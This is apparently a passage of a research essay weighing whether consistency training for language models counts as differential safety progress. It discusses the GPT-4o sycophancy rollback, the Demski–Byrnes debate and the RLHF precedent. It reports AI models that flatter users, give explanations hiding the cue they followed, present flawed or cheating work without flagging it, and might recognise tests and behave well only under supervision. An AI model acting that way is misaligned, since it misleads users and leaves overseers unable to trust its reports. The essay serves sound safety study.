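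In forecasting, too, Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but forcing one model's forecasts to be consistent did not reliably improve them. Similarly, BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy in most ordinary models and left their MMLU scores roughly unchanged, although reducing sycophancy might be expected to reduce capability if the correlation between the two in *Safetywashing* were causal.

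Comparisons across models are hard to interpret because models differ in many ways at once. A more capable model usually has more parameters and more training data, and its developer may also have spent more on teaching it not to be misled by users. Capability and consistency would then rise together across models even if neither affected the other. Consistency training, by contrast, changes a single model without altering its size or original training data. Models from the same family also share data and methods, so 26 models provide less evidence than 26 independent cases would.

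An average across models can also hide opposite effects. *I used safety benchmarks to test agentic scaffolding* describes a test of six frontier models in several scaffolds (software that turns a model into an agent). The same scaffold improved one model's sycophancy score and worsened another's.

Even if more capable models were clearly more consistent, that wouldn't show that capability alone improves consistency, because released models' scores already reflect whatever their developers did to make them consistent. Comparisons across models are better suited to predicting which kinds of inconsistency will persist if developers carry on as before.

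## What AI companies would have built anyway

AI companies would probably have developed much of consistency training without help from safety researchers. Customers want a model that gets the answer right every time, and training a model on its own majority answers is an inexpensive way to get closer to that. Companies have less to gain from making explanations faithful or removing flattery that users enjoy, so they are less likely to do that work without safety researchers.

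### Where the methods came from

Self-consistency decoding came from capability research. Wang and colleagues on Google Research's Brain Team published it in 2022 as a way to make models' reasoning more accurate. Earlier ways of choosing among a model's answers required a separately trained model or extra human labels, while taking a majority vote among the answers required neither. Before the end of that year, other researchers were fine-tuning a model on its majority answers, and in 2025 two groups published versions that used the vote as a reward. When several groups reach an idea this close together, none of them can have made it arrive much sooner.

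BCT and ACT came from safety research. Chua and colleagues developed BCT so that a model's explanations would reflect what had led to its answers. Their team included people at Anthropic, New York University, Oxford and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Google DeepMind developed ACT to help models resist sycophancy and jailbreaks without relying on outdated training data. Safety concerns also motivated contrast-consistent search and internal coherence maximization.

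However, the safety methods have precedents in ordinary machine learning. Irpan and colleagues trace theirs to *consistency regularization*, which trains a model to treat an example and an altered copy of it alike. By 2020, researchers had trained models to make the same prediction for both versions of an unlabelled example, much as BCT does with responses. Others had trained image networks to produce similar activations for a picture and a rotated copy, which is close to ACT. An engineer who wanted a chatbot to cope with odd wording could have started from the same work. Safety researchers' main contribution was arguably to choose what the model should ignore, such as a user's mistaken opinion.

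### What companies are known to use

There is good evidence that companies train on a model's own outputs, but weaker evidence that they use consistency training itself. Africa and Mani report that *rejection sampling* or *best-of-N selection* appears in the post-training of Llama, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Both techniques sample several responses and keep only the best, or those that pass some test. They also mention Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers, and reasoning systems in the style of OpenAI's o1, which they describe as choosing among several chains of thought.

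This counts as consistency training if the developer keeps the responses that match the model's own most common answer, but not if the developer keeps those that match an answer key, as in much of DeepSeek-R1's training, or those that a separate reward model scores highly. Constitutional AI falls somewhere in between, since the model corrects its own responses but written principles guide the corrections.

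Switching from rewarding answers that match an answer key to rewarding answers that match the majority of a model's samples would take little work and almost no extra computing power. A company that ran short of questions with known answers would have an obvious reason to try it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training process that could easily include such a reward. The company rates each response on several signals, including whether it is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it, and is always experimenting with new ones. The list of signals doesn't include agreement among samples, but it is open-ended. At least one large developer has very likely tried majority-vote rewards, though this is an inference from how easy they are to add and how well known they are.

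The documented uses of BCT and ACT are experimental. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, with both methods, but this doesn't show that Google sells a model trained this way. Their argument about stale training data still gives companies a commercial reason to adopt BCT. Wen and colleagues' assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet was also a research experiment.

A company's silence about a method is weak evidence that it doesn't use it, because companies guard these details. For example, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

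### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that commercial pressure can make a model more sycophantic and then force the company to correct it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model praised almost any idea a user proposed, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it supported delusions and destructive plans.

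OpenAI traced the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked helpful when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

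The update then passed through a review that was poorly suited to catching the fault:

- Standard tests of behaviour generally looked good.
- The small group of users who tried the model in a trial seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone.
- No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

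OpenAI sided with the users over the expert testers and released the model, which went against its own published policy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy.

After complaints from users and experts, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials went well.

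Companies therefore have a commercial reason to limit sycophancy, at least when it is bad enough to embarrass them. But this case was unusually easy to notice, because the change was sudden and reached everyone at once. A milder version might have pleased the trial users just as much without provoking complaints, and OpenAI would have had little reason to withdraw it.

OpenAI responded to the episode by announcing better tests, revised instructions and unspecified changes to training. A company can reduce sycophancy without inventing BCT, so a safety researcher needs to estimate when companies would have found any adequate fix, whether or not it used the same method.

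### Consistency that customers don't pay for

Customers can punish inconsistency only if they notice it. A business that runs an agent twice on the same task and gets different results will complain or switch to a competitor, so companies have a strong reason to improve agreement across samples on tasks with clear outcomes. But demand doesn't guarantee quick success. Rabanser and colleagues found that the reliability of agents has improved much less than their accuracy.

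Unfaithful explanations are much harder to notice. In one of Chua and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 answered a question about oil spills by explaining that they reduce the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt favoured a different option, it explained that oil can break down and increase those nutrients. Both explanations sound reasonable, and a customer who asks once sees only one of them.

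Chua and colleagues also checked 1,040 responses in which models had followed a misleading cue. For most kinds of cue, the models never mentioned it. The original GPT-3.5 mentioned a user's suggested answer in 4% of the cases where it had followed one. Human raters who reward convincing explanations could easily reward explanations that omit the cue, so ordinary feedback may do little to remove them and could make them more persuasive.

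Flattery is a different problem because users may notice it and like it. Pres and colleagues point out that training on human preferences can unintentionally reward a model for moving towards the user's beliefs. A company that measures success by ratings and repeat use may see a sycophantic model as an improvement. The harm, such as a bad decision the model encouraged, often comes later and doesn't show up in the rating.

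Jailbreaks mostly hurt people other than the customer, which would normally lead a company to spend too little on preventing them, but they can also bring the company bad publicity and lawsuits. This fits OpenAI's account of its process in 2025, in which tests for direct harm by malicious users could block a release, while the company mostly used tests for hallucination and deception to track progress. So companies already work on jailbreak resistance, which makes a safety researcher's work on it easier to replace than work on faithful explanations.

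These categories overlap. A model that keeps a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" is both less sycophantic and a better product for anyone who wants correct answers. The commercial case is weakest for users who would rather hear that they are right.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how to estimate what publication changes. Suppose a safety researcher publishes a method that improves models' capabilities as much as two weeks of ordinary progress would. Without the paper, a company would have found the method six months later.

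The table measures progress in weeks at the ordinary pace. It assumes that companies adopt the method immediately in both cases and that the whole industry gets it when the first company does.

| Weeks after publication | Progress with the paper | Progress without it | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 13 | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| 25 | 27 | 25 | 2 |
| 26 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| 52 | 54 | 54 | 0 |

A dangerous ability that requires 20 weeks of progress would arrive in week 18 instead of week 20. One that requires 40 weeks would arrive in week 38 either way. In general, if a method is worth $g$ weeks of progress and rediscovery takes $R$ weeks, the lead at time $t$ is

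$$\text{lead}(t)=\begin{cases}g & 0\le t<R\\ 0 & t\ge R\end{cases}$$

The six months determine how long the lead lasts, not how large it is, so it would be wrong to say the paper brought AI forward by six months.

Early gains can have a lasting effect if better models speed up research. Suppose the two-week lead makes research 1% faster for the 26 weeks before the rediscovery would have happened. The industry gains an extra 0.26 weeks, just under two days, and keeps that gain afterward. At 5%, the gain is about nine days. This extra progress could speed up later research, so the calculation is less reassuring if AI progress strongly accelerates further progress.

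The figures in the table also depend on the assumption that every company gets the method at the same time. A company that rediscovers it may keep it secret, and its competitors might then wait another year. In that case, publication would speed up those competitors by more than the table shows, even if it barely affected the most advanced company.

The same discount applies to the safety benefit. Suppose the method also prevents 50,000 sycophantic replies a week. If companies would have fixed the problem in 26 weeks anyway, publication prevents 1.3 million replies. If they would have taken three years, it prevents 7.8 million. The capability lead is two weeks in both cases.

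The safety benefit of publication can outlast its effect on capabilities only if companies can rediscover the capability gain without also getting the safety gain. If one training procedure produced both, a company that developed it to improve accuracy would also reduce sycophancy, and both effects of publication would end together. They can end at different times because companies may adopt majority-vote rewards for accuracy without ever training a model to ignore a user's opinion.

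### Faster research and shorter leads

Published ideas may matter more than they used to. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities, although computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train and that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

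Some of those gains came after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model, o3. The two models predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Consistency training also takes place after pretraining, in the stage called post-training. The comparison shows that ideas about post-training can improve capabilities a lot, but it doesn't show that consistency contributed anything to o3.

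If strong models need less computing power than outsiders had assumed, more groups can use a published idea. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) worries that this undermines plans to keep algorithmic research public while authorities monitor the largest computing clusters. A reply points out that McCandlish's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, but not necessarily the strongest.

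On the other hand, faster research should make rediscovery happen sooner. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its previous pace. The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

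If progress were twice as fast, the company in the worked example would rediscover the method after 13 weeks instead of 26, and it would need only one week of ordinary progress, instead of two, to match the method's gain. At 1.4 times the pace, rediscovery would take about 19 weeks. These figures assume that the discovery of this kind of idea speeds up by the same factor as overall model progress.

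AI seems to be doing a growing part of the research. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, using ratings by its own models. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

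$$(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{computing power})^{0.45}$$

Doubling the labour alone, human or AI, makes progress 46% faster. Doubling both makes it twice as fast.

The disagreement matters little for the time to rediscovery, since a company that tests ideas faster will find them sooner whatever makes it faster. It matters more for how a lead compounds. Suppose better AI alone doubled the pace of research over a year. A model two weeks ahead would then make research about 2.7% faster, and over 26 weeks that would produce a lasting lead of about five days. If AI accounted for less than half of the acceleration, the lasting lead would be less than two and a half days.

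Rediscovery won't speed up equally for every kind of consistency. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and an AI agent could test a majority-vote reward on a mathematics benchmark without much supervision. The faithfulness of an explanation is harder to score, and a company will assign agents to that problem only if it wants the answer.

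## Whether consistency research counts as differential safety progress

Training a model to ignore misleading opinions and jailbreak text is the best candidate for differential safety progress, because it makes models safer without making them noticeably more capable. Training a model on its own majority answers is the weakest candidate, because it mainly raises capability. Training for logical coherence is harder to judge, because the case for it depends on whether it can improve AI work that people can't check. Researchers disagree about whether that would help safety more than it would speed up the development of dangerous AI.

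### Two rules for research that helps both

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a principle of *differential technological development*. He argued that people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speed up the ones that protect against such threats. Because the principle is about the order in which technologies arrive, it can allow research that advances both safety and capabilities, provided the protection comes sooner relative to the danger.

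Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) set a stricter standard in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They warn that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and they judge safety research by whether it is "improving the balance between safety and general capabilities". They argue that safety researchers should aim to avoid general capability gains, even as a side effect.

Suppose a method halves the number of successful jailbreaks and also raises mathematics scores by five points. Under Bostrom's principle, a researcher weighs the protection against the faster progress. Under the stricter rule, the researcher looks for a version that halves the jailbreaks without changing mathematics scores. Such a version often exists for consistency training. For example, a team that uses BCT against sycophancy can train the model to copy a single response to the clean prompt. Training it on the majority answer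 instead would add a capability gain that the safety goal doesn't need.

Hendrycks and Mazeika count indirect contributions to safety as well as direct fixes for particular failures. For example, research can make a safety feature cheaper, so that developers are more likely to include it. This favours BCT because it needs no human labels.

### Demski's case for coherence

*Anti-Slop Interventions?* (Abram Demski, 2025) starts from a danger that the researcher John Wentworth had described. A company builds an AI that can speed up research and asks it how to control much more powerful successors. The AI returns a convincing but wrong proposal. Nobody can test the proposal safely, because a real test would mean building the dangerous successor. The company believes it has solved the problem and goes ahead. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns scheming, in which a model deliberately deceives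 its developers, but the AI in this story has no bad intentions. It produces *slop*, work that looks fine at first glance but fails under inspection.

Demski found the story plausible because, when he asked the models of the time for help with new mathematics, they wrote proofs that assumed what they were supposed to prove. He noted that he could always ask for a proof that a computer can check, and AI systems have since written such proofs for famous open problems, so the example is less convincing now. But a computer can't check whether a plan for controlling a future AI will work, so the worry still applies to the case that matters most to his argument.

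Demski's remedy is to make models more coherent. He wants a model's values to guide it even in settings that don't seem to involve ethics, such as programming, and its knowledge to be available wherever it is relevant. A coherent model would also correct its mistakes instead of defending them, and would know the limits of its knowledge. Consistency training has so far covered only parts of this list. BCT discourages a model from inventing reasons for a user's wrong answer, and deductive closure training helps it use a new fact when answering other questions. Demski mentions jailbreaks as a sign that models' values don't guide them broadly enough, but doubts that stopping jailbreaks would fully fix this.

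Demski accepts that coherence would speed up capabilities progress. In his example, someone invents a way for a model to use whatever it has learned in almost any context. If the inventor keeps the method secret, a model built two years later produces brilliant arguments for inadequate safety measures. Companies adopt the measures, keep scaling up, and humanity dies out. If the inventor publishes the method, AI progresses faster, but the later model gives realistic assessments of safety proposals, and good arguments win more often. He admits that the invented method is unrealistically good.

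He therefore doesn't claim that coherence research passes the usual test. He thinks putting safety and capabilities on one scale and maximizing the difference is too simple. He compares the choice to deciding whether to give magic shoes to a reckless teenager who keeps running near cliffs. The shoes would make the teenager faster, but also quicker to react and somewhat wiser. Someone who mainly wants the teenager to reach adulthood might hand over the shoes, even though a fall could then come sooner.

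### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that an AI that produces slop is just an AI that doesn't work very well. If its safety ideas sound good but fail, its ideas for improving itself should fail too, and then it can't build a powerful successor. Demski answered that quick feedback protects some kinds of work from slop. A company can soon find out whether a change raises a model's scores and discard it if it doesn't, but finding out whether the change will cause trouble several model generations later takes longer.

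The main disagreement is over how much progress against slop would speed up dangerous AI relative to useful AI. Byrnes thinks the biggest obstacle to dangerous superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is getting AI to form a coherent and correct understanding of any complex subject, which is nearly the same as getting it not to produce slop. If so, a day of progress against slop would bring dangerous AI a day closer. Another commenter had in mind a more favorable ratio, with useful abilities arriving three days sooner for every day that dangerous ones did.

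An invented example shows how much depends on the rate. Suppose AI becomes useful for safety research in 100 days and dangerous in 130. People complete one unit of safety work a day without AI help and $r$ units a day with it, so they complete $100+30r$ units before the danger arrives. Bringing the useful abilities forward by $s$ days and the dangerous ones by $d$ days changes that total by

$$r(s-d)-s$$

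At three days for one, the change is $2r-3$, so the trade is a net gain if AI help makes researchers more than 1.5 times as productive. At one for one, the change is $-1$ for any $r$, because the useful period stays the same length and everyone has one less day to prepare.

Demski's argument concerns $r$. If less slop raised $r$ from 2.0 to 2.1, the 30 days of AI help would yield 3 more units, enough to outweigh a lost day. Byrnes could answer that an AI that helps more with safety research is simply a more capable AI, and would help just as much with building its successor. They disagree about whether anything can raise $r$ without also raising $d$ by a lot.

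### Waiting, cliffs and ignored warnings

Byrnes also argued that safety researchers lose nothing by waiting, because superintelligence will need this kind of understanding anyway, and its costs and benefits will arrive at some point before then. Safety researchers can do other useful work until capabilities researchers find it. Finding it early would help only if something else then delayed superintelligence for longer than it would have after a later discovery. Byrnes considered whether a shortage of computing power could cause such a delay, and rejected the idea because he thinks the world already has far more than superintelligence needs. Kaplan stresses both algorithms and computing power in his account of recent progress, which doesn't settle whether computing power could be the bottleneck.

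Demski answered that the shape of an AI's abilities matters as well as their overall level. He pictures tasks on a map, with the easy ones in the middle. A sloppy AI does very well out to some edge and then fails abruptly. People who have only tried it on the easier tasks assume it will do well on the next one too, and an AI that can't detect its own blind spots makes the same mistake. If its abilities declined gradually, users would have some warning.

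The experiments suggest that consistency training with majority-vote rewards would make these cliffs harder to see. Disagreement among a model's samples is a rough warning that it has reached its limits, and this training removes the disagreement even where the majority answer is wrong. Making answers agree is therefore quite different from Demski's aim of making a model aware of what it doesn't know.

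Demski assumes that an AI that says "I don't know" is much better than one that offers a convincing wrong answer. He concedes that if companies would press on regardless, sharing almost any insight relevant to capabilities with them is a bad idea, which could undo his case. Byrnes expects that somebody will press on. OpenAI's release of the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts gives Byrnes some support, but those doubts were vague, and a specific warning about a catastrophe might carry more weight.

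Instead of publishing such ideas, another commenter on Demski's post would share them only with a few trusted people, and take them to the leading companies if those companies ever made a joint effort on safety with a few months to spare. Demski thought this plan was doomed because he expected that training runs would cost more by then and that outsiders would find it harder to influence anyone.

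None of the methods tested so far comes close to supplying the broad understanding that Byrnes fears or the sound judgement that Demski wants. Majority-vote rewards mostly help a model give answers it could already reach, and BCT hardly changes accuracy on ordinary questions. Byrnes's objection would apply fully to a method that made a model's knowledge available in every context, which is roughly what deductive closure training attempts on a small scale.

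### Work that looks better than it is

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives more recent evidence of slop. It draws on one researcher's use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult tasks. In the researcher's experience, AI outputs were improving faster in appearance than in quality, especially where the work was hard to check.

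In one case, an AI built a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but some of the intermediate answers appeared in the questions. When asked to show some of the data, it presented a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem, but it pointed out the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any issues. In another case, an AI merged several approaches to a task and didn't clearly flag that the best-scoring one was cheating, although it said so immediately when asked.

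These are failures of consistency because the model's description of its work depended on how the researcher phrased the request, even though the model could already give the better description. A developer could in principle treat the answer to "are there any issues?" as the clean response and train the model to give the same information in its ordinary reports. Nobody has tested BCT or OPCT this way, but doing so would apply them to a safety problem without any obvious need to raise mathematics scores.

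Agreement between two copies of a model would be a poor target, however. Redwood Research describes AI reviewers that accepted misleading write-ups, sometimes even when instructed to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs that cheated could achieve less and still look better to the reviewer. Rewarding the worker and reviewer for agreeing could therefore teach the worker to be more persuasive. Prompts and reviews the researcher tailored to particular problems solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

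The post is a partial answer to Byrnes's one-for-one rate. Redwood Research argues that sloppy work already hurts safety research slightly more than capabilities research, because more safety research is hard to check. It expects the gap to grow as companies fix the faults that customers notice. Work on the remaining faults would then help safety more than capabilities.

There is also a reason to welcome some elicitation. The risk that a model will scheme, and the damage it could do, depend mostly on its underlying ability. If the model is careless, its developers bear that risk without getting the full benefit in safety research. Eliciting better work from the same model would increase that benefit without adding much to the risk. This argument doesn't cover misuse, since an attacker also benefits from a model that uses its abilities more reliably. A company could also use the improved model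 to build the next one sooner.

The evidence is limited because it comes from personal experience rather than a controlled comparison, the tasks were unusually hard, and newer models have replaced both versions of Opus. The researcher gave a 70% chance that these problems would shrink greatly within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty, and a 45% chance that they would nearly disappear. The researcher was much more pessimistic about work that experts disagree on and nobody can check quickly.

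Redwood Research therefore recommends that safety researchers concentrate on conceptual work that is very hard to check and leave ordinary software engineering to the companies. It also suggests pressing companies to shift some effort from raw capability to reducing sloppiness. It admits in the post that even work on the hard cases can be hard to keep differential, because a fix may make the company that adopts it more successful and so speed up its research.

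### Could inconsistency protect us?

Another objection is that people are safer with an incoherent AI. A model that changes course from one attempt to the next can't easily carry out a long harmful plan. Hägele and colleagues found that errors become less consistent over longer stretches of reasoning, which gives this idea some support. If consistency training removed this inconsistency, a model with bad aims might pursue them more effectively.

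But inconsistency also makes faults harder to find in testing. Suppose an agent does something destructive in 1% of its runs. A tester who watches 50 runs has a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong, while a company that uses the agent a thousand times is almost certain to see it happen at least once. If the agent misbehaved every time, the first test would reveal it. Inconsistency therefore protects people mainly against plans that need many correct steps in a row, and that protection weakens anyway as models get better at long tasks.

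Pres and colleagues discuss a more specific danger. A model that has to behave consistently across many situations and match its own descriptions of itself could learn a single picture of what it is, what it tends to do and how people treat it, which would be simpler than memorizing a huge number of separate rules. This *self-model* might let it connect general knowledge about AI testing with the conversation it is in, and work out that it is probably being tested. If its aims were bad, it could then behave well under supervision and wait to act on them.

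Pres and colleagues reply that consistent models should be easier to oversee. An auditor who can trust a model's account of itself can ask about its intentions instead of searching for a prompt that exposes them. They cite at least one recorded case of a model reporting its own misalignment. They also argue that a deceptive strategy becomes harder to keep up as consistency rules cover more situations. They still want developers to test for deception and for awareness of being tested, and they don't propose making models perfectly consistent.

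The reply works less well for deceptive models. Explanation training greatly improved an auditor's predictions of when a Llama model would refuse, but nothing suggests that the model was trying to deceive anyone. A model that consistently pretends to be harmless would satisfy most consistency rules, and Pres and colleagues concede that consistent behaviour and explanations don't guarantee honesty. A rule that compared the model's behaviour with and without supervision would expose the pretence, but only if the model believed during some of its training that nobody was watching. A model with a self-model would be harder to fool in that way.

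No experiment has yet measured whether consistency training produces a self-model. The risk seems small when BCT trains a model not to be swayed by a user's opinions, since the model only has to ignore one kind of sentence. The risk would be larger for training that makes a model's behaviour and self-description match in many settings, but that training would also help auditors most.

### What happened with RLHF

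Safety researchers have faced this choice before, with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, developers ask people to compare a model's answers, train a second model to predict their preferences, and reward the first model for answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards aligned AI. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI's actions and a deceptive model might cause harm before anyone could correct it.

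Christiano (2023) defends RLHF research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. A commenter on the post found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT, which they thought differed little from GPT-3 except for RLHF. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of research investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value.

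According to another comment, the world probably would not have gone without RLHF for long. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, already specialized in reinforcement learning, so his team would probably have developed RLHF or something equally good. The same kind of counterfactual argument reduces both the harm attributable to majority-vote rewards and the credit for any safety benefit.

The critic's estimate is a guess, but it exposes a gap in the evidence on consistency. ChatGPT became popular because ordinary people found it easy to use, an improvement that MMLU and GSM8K would hardly register. BCT could likewise improve a product without raising its benchmark scores, and so speed up AI development by attracting customers and investment. The effect is probably much smaller than RLHF's, because BCT repairs one weakness in a chatbot that people already use, whereas RLHF helped turn a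 text predictor into a chatbot.

A safety method can also cause a new safety problem. RLHF rewards answers that people like, which is one source of the sycophancy that BCT tries to remove. Consistency training can similarly amplify sycophancy in a model that is already sycophantic.

Christiano himself doesn't think research on RLHF is automatically good for the world. He wants alignment researchers to work on real alignment problems and to stop treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. Similarly, a paper that reports more agreement among a model's samples hasn't shown that the model is safer unless it also shows which harmful behaviour became rarer.

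### Applying the same tests to each kind of consistency

Three tests follow from these arguments: how much the training improves general ability, whether it improves safety by more than that general gain would explain, and what new evidence would reverse the conclusion.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use a scale that helps with the first two. A system that succeeds with probability $p$ has

$$k=-\log_{10}(1-p)$$

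The table converts some of the earlier results to *nines* of reliability. A success rate of 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four, so each extra nine means a tenth as many failures. A dash marks experiments whose main results cover accuracy only.

| Training | Safety failures | Change in nines | General accuracy | Change in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote reward, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | – | – | MATH-500: 48.6% → 63.7% | +0.15 |
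| Deductive closure training, Llama-2-7B | – | – | CREAK: 71.7% → 83.5% | +0.23 |
| BCT against sycophancy, GPT-3.5 | Biased reasoning on new cues: 43% → 27% | +0.20 | Clean prompts: 62.9% → 61.5% | −0.02 |
| OPCT against jailbreaks, three models | Successful attacks: 96% → 0.4% | +2.4 | MATH-500: 86.9% → 78.7% | −0.21 |

The scale treats a tenfold drop in wrong mathematics answers as equal to a tenfold drop in successful jailbreaks, so it can't be used to decide which matters more. But with BCT and OPCT, successful jailbreaks fell while wrong mathematics answers rose, which is a capability loss on these tests however the two are weighted.

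Research on agreement across samples has a weak claim to being differential safety progress. Majority-vote rewards produce a clear general gain on tasks where a vote is possible, with little sign of any further safety gain. An agent that does the same thing every time is easier to test, but companies already have good reason to build one. The research fails the stricter rule outright, and it fails Bostrom's unless the extra accuracy goes mainly into safety research, which no one can ensure once a method is published. This judgment would change if agreement proved to be a reliable sign of correctness on work that people can't check, but the evidence on shared mistakes suggests that it isn't.

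Training for invariance to framing has the strongest claim to count as differential safety progress. Training against misleading opinions improves general ability by close to zero, and jailbreak training tends to lower it. Accuracy on clean prompts hardly changes, so the safety gain can't be a by-product of greater knowledge. These methods meet even the stricter rule, though a model that refuses too many harmless requests is safer at the expense of usefulness. A large gain on long agentic tasks, which the studies didn't measure, could reverse this conclusion. So could proof that the training routinely teaches models to hide an influence they still follow, as BCT did in two open models. A developer can reduce that second risk by choosing RMCT.

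Whether training for logical coherence counts as differential safety progress depends on the method. Deductive closure training raises factual accuracy but has no measured safety benefit, so the case for it as safety work is weak. The case for internal coherence maximization is stronger, because much of safety research consists of the hard-to-label tasks that Wen and colleagues had in mind. But companies can also use it to reduce the number of labels they need for other work. It would count as differential progress if it found correct answers to questions whose answers the developers didn't know but outside examiners did. If it instead picked out the most prominent concept, as similar methods did with political leaning, it would still improve capabilities on easy tasks but would give developers false confidence on hard ones.

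Work on consistency between what a model says about itself and what it does should be judged separately. Behaviour training improved one model's HarmBench result by about 1.5 nines, and explanation training made the model easier to predict. Neither result requires the model to become better at mathematics or programming, so this work looks like differential safety progress so far. It has been tested much less than BCT, and it carries the greatest risk of producing a self-model. Developers should revise this judgment if trained models become better at recognizing tests, or if their self-descriptions stop predicting their behaviour when they believe nobody is checking.
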